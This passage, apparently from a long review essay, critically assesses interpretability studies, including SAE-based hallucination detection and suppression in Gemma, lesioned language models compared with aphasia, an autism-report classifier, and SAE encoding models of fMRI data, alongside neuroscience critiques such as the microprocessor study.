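They do compare it with existing detection methods on other tasks, using a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, their best layer scored 70.8 and the best competing method 68.9. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages, they scored 53.9 and the best competing method 66.4. They did better on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but their method was trained on labelled examples of hallucination, while competing methods such as perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under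 the model, need no such training. A fairer comparison would be with a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* makes that comparison in a 27-billion-parameter model, testing how well each method tells names familiar to the model from unfamiliar ones. The best SAE feature scored 0.814, where 0.5 is chance, and the simple classifier 0.887, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. These results give little sign that an SAE improves prediction, though it may make predictions easier to interpret.

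To test causation, Suresh and colleagues set the ten features that mattered most to the regression at layer 11 to zero while Gemma read the article. They added back the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that only the ten features changed and the SAE's own errors did not affect the summaries. In the 252 cases with the highest ratings, the average fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

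Some of that fall may be regression to the mean. The team chose these cases because their ratings were extreme, and a rating depends partly on chance details of the particular summary. Gemma ran without randomness, so repeating the experiment unchanged would have produced the same summaries. But almost any disturbance would have changed them, and the new summaries would probably have scored less badly on average. Switching off ten random features would show how much of the fall comes from this. The appendix describing the experiment has no such control, although the CLIP steering study, by several of the same people, did include one.

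The appendix also doesn't describe choosing the ten features on one set of articles and suppressing them on another. It gives no results for the remaining 754 articles, where suppressing them might have made good summaries worse. The importance score used to choose the features squares their weights, so a feature associated with faithful summaries can rank as high as one associated with hallucinated ones. This ranking therefore can't establish Suresh and colleagues' claim that the ten features drive hallucination.

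Their examples of corrected summaries are mixed. Gemma's original summary of an article about a review of care homes in Wales included a made-up completion date. The new summary omits the date but gives little more than the article's topic. Because the rating covers only faithfulness, a model can improve its score by making fewer claims. In another example, the change clearly helped, replacing a vague remark about staying positive with an informative account of a boy's illness.

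The team says it is not yet known how the findings apply to models with 10 to 100 billion parameters or more, and leaves longer texts and more random output for future work. Mila's article about the paper is much bolder. It promises a method "to detect and eliminate hallucinations" and has a section headed "Ready for deployment", but the average after treatment was still 0.72, which is far from elimination. Vicentino's study seems to be the closest test on a larger model, although it uses a different task, and its title suggests that steering several features induced hallucinations rather than improving the model's calibration.

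The experiment is still worth repeating because the missing controls would be easy to add. A researcher could choose the features on half of the articles, suppress them on the other half, compare the effect with that of suppressing random features that are about equally active, and report the results for every article. If the fall still appeared, it would be good evidence that these features contribute to hallucination in Gemma.

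### Damaging language models as strokes damage brains

Neurologists learned much of what they know about language from aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In 2026 several teams damaged language models and compared the models' errors with those of patients. These studies apply the neuroscience method most directly, though Bzdok was not involved in them.

In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) propose using stroke patients as an outside check on claims about language models. They began with people who had aphasia after a stroke, 214 for a picture-naming test and 184 for a sentence-completion test. They used regression to estimate how much the stroke had damaged each of 24 brain regions, based on each person's mix of errors. The estimates were only moderately accurate, with an R² of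 0.26 for the best region.

Next they added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a 13-billion-parameter model and gave it the same tests. They used the regression to predict the brain lesion of a patient with the same mix of errors. They then compared the predicted lesion with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar, and with those of five random patients. The predicted lesion matched those of the similar patients better in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

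This result is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. The regression had learned from these same patients which lesions go with which errors, so it should tend to return a lesion like theirs for any similar mix of errors, even one a researcher made up. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a secondary finding, that errors of meaning and errors of sound point to different pathways in the brain, but it affects the main result too. Running made-up error profiles through the same procedure would show whether the language model contributes anything. Fridriksson and a co-author have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

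*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) reports that particular kinds of damage to a model can reproduce an individual stroke survivor's full mix of naming errors. Formal paraphasias, which are real words that sound like the right one, such as "sheep" for "sheet", were a partial exception because they were much rarer in the model than in the patients who mostly make such errors. Fridriksson and colleagues also saw few sound-based errors, and they point out that language models work with tokens and have no step for assembling sounds.

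Naming errors fall into a handful of types, so a search through many kinds of damage has a fair chance of matching any given patient. Models resemble patients less when errors are sorted into finer categories. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set some or all of the weights to zero in parts of five models with about a billion parameters each. They checked 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms and compared them with 6,000 responses from people with and without aphasia. Every symptom they tested for appeared in the models, but the symptoms' frequencies and combinations differed greatly from those in human aphasia. The researchers conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the human brain happens to organise language, and don't follow from damage to just any language system. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a single layer's component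 produced no detectable symptoms.

Roll and colleagues treat a lesion as a stress test of the whole model and don't infer from it what the removed part normally does, because removing a part can put the network into a state that never occurred in training. Other parts may then fail because their input is unusual. If removing a part ruins the model's grammar, that part doesn't necessarily handle grammar.

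Neuropsychologists have traditionally looked for crossed deficits, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B and another loses B but keeps A. This pattern rules out the simplest alternative to separate machinery, that B is just the harder task. But Roll and colleagues cite 1993 work in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging a small network that had no separate modules. So even crossed deficits don't prove that two abilities have separate machinery.

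Han and colleagues found crossed deficits between language and reasoning in much larger models. Models with damaged language units made grammatical errors but could mostly still reason, while those with damaged units for physical reasoning wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. The researchers also took more precautions. They disabled the most important units for a task by giving each one the activation it would have had for a slightly different problem, such as a sum with one number changed. This kept the units within a normal range, which makes it less likely that strange inputs caused the failures. Setting the units to zero gave similar results.

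The separation was clearer for some abilities than for others. Disrupting units for formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and code, lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal tasks and 3.0% elsewhere. Disrupting units for social reasoning lowered it by 7.9% on other social tasks and 2.0% elsewhere. The groups don't seem to simply reflect vocabulary, such as words for people in social problems and objects in physical ones. GPT-2 represents such words but can't solve the reasoning problems, and it showed only a division between language and everything else.

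However, attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used to find these units, can miss units that the model needs. A unit's score depends on how much its activation changes between two versions of a problem, so a unit that is necessary for every sum scores zero if its activation is the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. If the four domains share such units, the study would miss them, and the domains would look more separate than they are.

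## What brain research can take back, and where the comparison fails

Most of the experiments so far apply a method from brain research to AI. Bzdok has argued more openly for borrowing in the opposite direction, from AI to brain research. He makes his fullest case in *Data science opportunities of large language models for neuroscience and biomedicine* (2024), a *Neuron* article he wrote with five others, including Siva Reddy, a language researcher at Mila.

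They propose that neuroscientists use language models to add information to existing datasets, summarise research for groups that don't read one another's work, combine very different kinds of data about the brain, and help decide "which cognitive concepts most usefully grasp phenomena in the brain". The last proposal is an early form of the "audit and edit" idea from Bzdok's interview. If the brain treats "working memory" as one thing, that concept should predict brain activity better than rival ways of dividing up the same tasks. A language model could suggest divisions that no neuroscientist has thought of.

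In Mila's *How LLMs can push the boundaries of health research*, Bzdok explains that researchers first have to recast brain data as sequences, the form that language models handle best. He also accepts that a panel of experts may have to check the results, but still expects to save a lot of time. Later that year, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) gave some support to the idea that models can make good use of a literature too big for any person. The finding is weaker evidence about the field's concepts, because a model could predict results well using the existing concepts even if they are poor.

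He went further in McGill University's *Making AI a partner in neuroscientific discovery* (2024), saying that "certain things about the brain may be unknowable" and that language models might still bring clinical progress "even if we don't fully grasp the way they reach conclusions". This is defensible for treatments, since a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. But the part of the proposal that involves testing concepts needs interpretability, because a researcher who can't tell which concepts a model used hasn't learned which ones fit the brain.

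### What clinicians notice in autistic children

The worked example is the autism study that Jack Stanley, Bzdok and four colleagues published in *Cell* in March 2025. According to IVADO's *Autism* (2026), the study used 4,272 reports on 1,080 children from one specialised clinic in Montreal. Clinicians with 5 to 20 years of experience wrote the reports in French, before anyone had reached a diagnosis. Nobody told them to follow the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which puts social difficulties at the centre of autism.

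The team took a language model that had already learned from hundreds of millions of general sentences and trained it to distinguish the children with a confirmed diagnosis from those with a suspected one. According to Mila's *Using LLMs to better understand autism diagnosis*, they added an attention module that works on whole sentences instead of single words. Such a module gives each sentence in a report a weight, and sentences with larger weights count more in the prediction. The researchers could then read the most heavily weighted sentences to see what they described.

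They mostly described repetitive behaviour, special interests, and unusual responses to sights and sounds. Social difficulties counted for less. The word "flapping", which describes a characteristic hand movement, was 21.5 times more frequent in reports on children who turned out to be autistic than in reports on the others. "We're not saying the social factor is irrelevant," Bzdok told IVADO, but he thinks the field has had the relative weights reversed for forty years.

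That conclusion is too strong, because every child in the study had come to the clinic with suspected autism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 out of 100 autistic children at the clinic have trouble making friends, as do 90 out of 100 of the others, and that 40 of the autistic children flap their hands but only two of the others do. A model that has to separate the two groups will rely on flapping rather than friendships, even though more than twice as many of the autistic children have trouble with friends. Laurent Mottron, the study's autism specialist, gives the example of a child with severe ADHD, who may drive other children away by acting impulsively and end up as isolated as an autistic child.

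So the study is evidence about which signs help experienced clinicians decide difficult cases, but it doesn't show that social difficulties are a minor part of autism. The figure for flapping is also only a ratio. A word that appears in 43 of 1,000 reports on autistic children and 2 of 1,000 reports in the other group has a ratio of 21.5, but it is still missing from most of the reports on autistic children.

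Another difficulty is that the diagnoses are clinical judgements. Mottron says that informal descriptions become "a better predictor than genetics and imaging combined". But the descriptions have an advantage, because clinicians' observations feed into the diagnosis, while genes and brain scans mostly don't. If the clinicians share a bias, the model will learn it. Mila reports that expert collaborators later confirmed the findings from their own experience, which is not an independent check. Reports from other clinics, written by people with different training, would be a better check.

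IVADO says the long-term aim is for the data itself, rather than committees of experts, to revise the diagnostic criteria. But the data in this case consists of experts' opinions, so Mottron was more accurate when he described such a revision to McGill University as a complement to expert panels. When asked what clinicians could now change, Bzdok answered that they must keep to the official criteria.

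The study uses a simpler kind of interpretability than Bzdok's later work. The abstract of a talk on it, UQAM's *LLMs as Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (2024), mentions a "mechanistic explanatory strategy", but the module traces a prediction back to sentences in the input rather than to parts of the model that carry out steps. A natural check on the sentence weights is to delete the highlighted sentences and see whether the prediction changes, which is ablation applied to the text.

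### Reading brain scans with a sparse autoencoder

The autism study involved no brain data. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) use SAEs in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* and come much closer to testing concepts against the brain. Bzdok was not involved in their study.

Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a powerful MRI scanner. Lepori and colleagues ran the same sentences through the language model Gemma-2-2b and used an encoding model to predict each voxel's response. Encoding models normally use the language model's raw activations, in this case 2,304 numbers that mean nothing to a reader. They replaced these with the 32,000 features of an SAE, averaged over each sentence. They also added surprisal, which measures how improbable a sentence is according to the language model and roughly indicates how hard it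 is to process.

For each voxel, a regression selected the most useful features, 18 on average. These features predicted the brain's responses about as well as the raw activations did, and they were easier to interpret.

They began with voxels that earlier work had already characterised. Surprisal alone was enough to explain the responses of voxels that respond to difficult sentences, but the features were also needed for those that respond to abstract sentences. A feature for scenery was associated with a weaker response in 156 of 160 of these voxels, and one for emotions with a stronger response in 144. This fits what we would expect, since descriptions of places are very concrete.

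Lepori and colleagues then studied voxels that respond reliably to language but fit neither pattern. In a sample of 160, they found 32 that shared a profile of responding to relationships and emotions, people doing things, and pronouns. They searched another 1,490 voxels for the same profile. Five of the eight people had enough close matches to analyse, and 80% of those matches lay in a region near the back of the left temporal lobe that neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people's minds. Of the voxels that the same features predicted well but in a different pattern, only 23% lay there. The search ignored location, so this clustering is good evidence that the profile is real. Lepori and colleagues didn't run the functional localizer for the brain's system for understanding other minds, so they don't claim that these voxels are part of it.

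This is the closest yet to the hope expressed in the *Neuron* article. The "people" category came from features that an SAE had learned from a language model, so a neuroscientist didn't have to propose it in advance.

The doubts about SAEs apply only partly to brain research. Lepori and colleagues argue that a feature doesn't need to play a causal role in the language model here, as long as people can interpret it and it predicts the brain's response. That seems right, but it makes a lot depend on interpreting the feature correctly. Two of the widely shared features tracked the number of tokens in a sentence. Since the sentences all had the same number of words, these features were really responding to rare words, which the model splits into several tokens. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs would make a useful comparison.

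All eight people also heard the same sentences. If the sentences about scenery happened to share some other property, the scenery feature would show up in every brain because of that property. The researchers repeated their comparison of brain regions on two other datasets, with different people and texts, and again found that language areas towards the front of the brain depended more on difficulty, and those in the temporal lobe more on content. The names of the features need a similar test with new sentences.

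### What researchers can reach in a brain

Lepori and colleagues found that their encoding models relied heavily on the SAE's 128 most general features, only 0.4% of its dictionary. They take this as a sign that brains and language models share some of their main ways of organising language. But voxels are so coarse that they could hide any finer distinctions the brain makes. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a set of coarse features could also have failed to predict brain activity at all.

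The problem is hard to avoid in people because, as BrainPost's *Using Large Language Models to Map Grammar in the Brain* explains, researchers record from single human neurons only in patients who are already having an operation, for example for epilepsy. Bzdok acknowledges part of this limit in his workshop report, in his remark about direct recordings.

Lepori and colleagues' method transfers to brain research because, unlike attribution patching, it needs full access only to the language model. Intervening in the brain itself is harder. Researchers can partly get around this difficulty by using a language model to design sentences that should excite or quiet a chosen group of voxels, then playing them to someone in a scanner, which Lepori and colleagues suggest as a next step. This would be a real intervention, but a sentence affects many parts of the brain at once, whereas steering a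 feature in a model changes only that feature at first.

Better access wouldn't solve everything either. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning borrow from each other, cites a theoretical result that, in the worst case, the number of experiments needed to fully understand a network's circuits grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Just 20 neurons can be silenced in more than a million combinations. Real networks may be much easier than the worst case, but interpretability researchers can't rely on brute force any more than neuroscientists can.

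### Learning from far more text than a child hears

In his workshop report, Bzdok himself raised the objection about data. How much it matters depends on the claim. Lepori and colleagues use Gemma to describe sentences, and a description can be useful however the model learned to produce it. They write that brains and language models presumably arrive at their representations by very different means. The objection is much stronger against treating a language model as a theory of how people acquire language.

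Some researchers treat the gap as a problem to work on. In the BabyLM Challenge, for instance, they look to infants for ideas about more efficient learning algorithms. Here brain research would contribute to the design of AI rather than to its interpretation. Sussillo (2026) is a computational neuroscientist who has worked for almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. In *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?*, he thinks that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still help AI in the long term.

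### Similar activity from different causes

An encoding model can predict brain activity for a reason unrelated to how the brain works. The neuroscientist Toneva (2026) gives an example in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*. Language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that represents written word length can predict activity in a brain region that responds to spoken word length.

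Her team confirmed this by finding and disrupting the model's information about word length, after which the model could no longer predict the auditory cortex. This is probably the best reply to the objection, because it uses interpretability to find out why a model predicts the brain. But Toneva points out that her team became suspicious only because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. In a less familiar region, like the one with the "people" voxels, researchers might not think to look for the equivalent of word length.

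She concludes that neuroscientists should treat AI models as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies, rather than as theories of the brain. Researchers have to find out how the organism works before asking which findings apply to people. Bzdok's remark about making progress without understanding the models seems hard to reconcile with this view, though he was talking mainly about treatments.

Toneva also proposes "brain-tuning", in which researchers train a model further on brain recordings from people listening to a story or watching a film. Brain-tuned models can predict activity in new people hearing new stories, and their predictions rely on more than word length. This makes them better subjects to study, but the training rewards prediction, so researchers still have to check for new accidental correlations. Brain-tuning also needs more brain data than a single study usually provides.

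Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) are less cautious. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, they argue that brains may have converged on a computational strategy similar to that of language models, in which many units together represent a word in its context. This is plausible, but the similarity is very general, because two networks could both spread meaning across many units and still carry out completely different steps. Bzdok's comparison between positional encoding and populations of neurons has the same weakness.

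The name "neural network" doesn't help settle whether the comparison with brains holds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces it to a 1943 model by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which a neuron is a switch that is either on or off. The model left out the great variety of cells in real brains.

### A computer chip that neuroscience couldn't explain

The most awkward objection is that neuroscience's methods may not explain brains very well, in which case interpretability researchers may be borrowing the wrong tools. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried some of those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I.

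They used an exact simulation of the chip, with 3,510 transistors, and treated the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* as its behaviours. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another doesn't, so a neuroscientist would be wrong to conclude that a few of them are "Donkey Kong transistors".

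An analysis of the wiring was also misleading, because it sorted the transistors into several types when the chip physically has only one. The groups reflected something real about the connections, but they came nowhere near explaining how the chip works.

One good reply is that a chip runs whatever program is in its memory, so nobody should expect any of its transistors to be specific to *Donkey Kong*, whereas a trained network stores what it has learned in its weights and could have parts that specialise. Jonas and Kording also say that their experiment might have been more meaningful if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of playing a whole game. Han and colleagues come closer to that by using pairs of sums that differ by one digit.

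The study is harder to rebut as a criticism of data-driven research. Jonas and Kording had perfect data about every transistor and still couldn't recover the chip's design from it. Bzdok agrees that a lack of data isn't the main obstacle, and told McGill University that neuroscientists are "drowning in information but starving for knowledge". He proposes more powerful analysis, using language models. The chip study suggests that this may not be enough without some idea of what kind of explanation to look for.

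Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly complain that many AI interpretability studies find a part of a model that affects its behaviour and call that an explanation. In one of their examples, researchers located the layers of a GPT model that carry a fact, but changing those layers didn't edit the fact as expected. Neuroscientists similarly knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood them better only after someone had worked out what steps processing speech might require.

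Vilas and colleagues therefore want researchers to say what a system computes and why, what steps it takes, and which parts carry out each step. By that standard, Han and colleagues have found units that matter for arithmetic but haven't explained how the models add. The Dallas and Austin example comes closer because it includes the steps.

Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are already known before trusting them on brains. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs this way on artificial activations, and most did badly. Neuroscientists could run the same kind of test on simulated voxels by mixing features they chose themselves, adding as much noise as a real scanner produces, and checking whether Lepori and colleagues' method picks out the right features.
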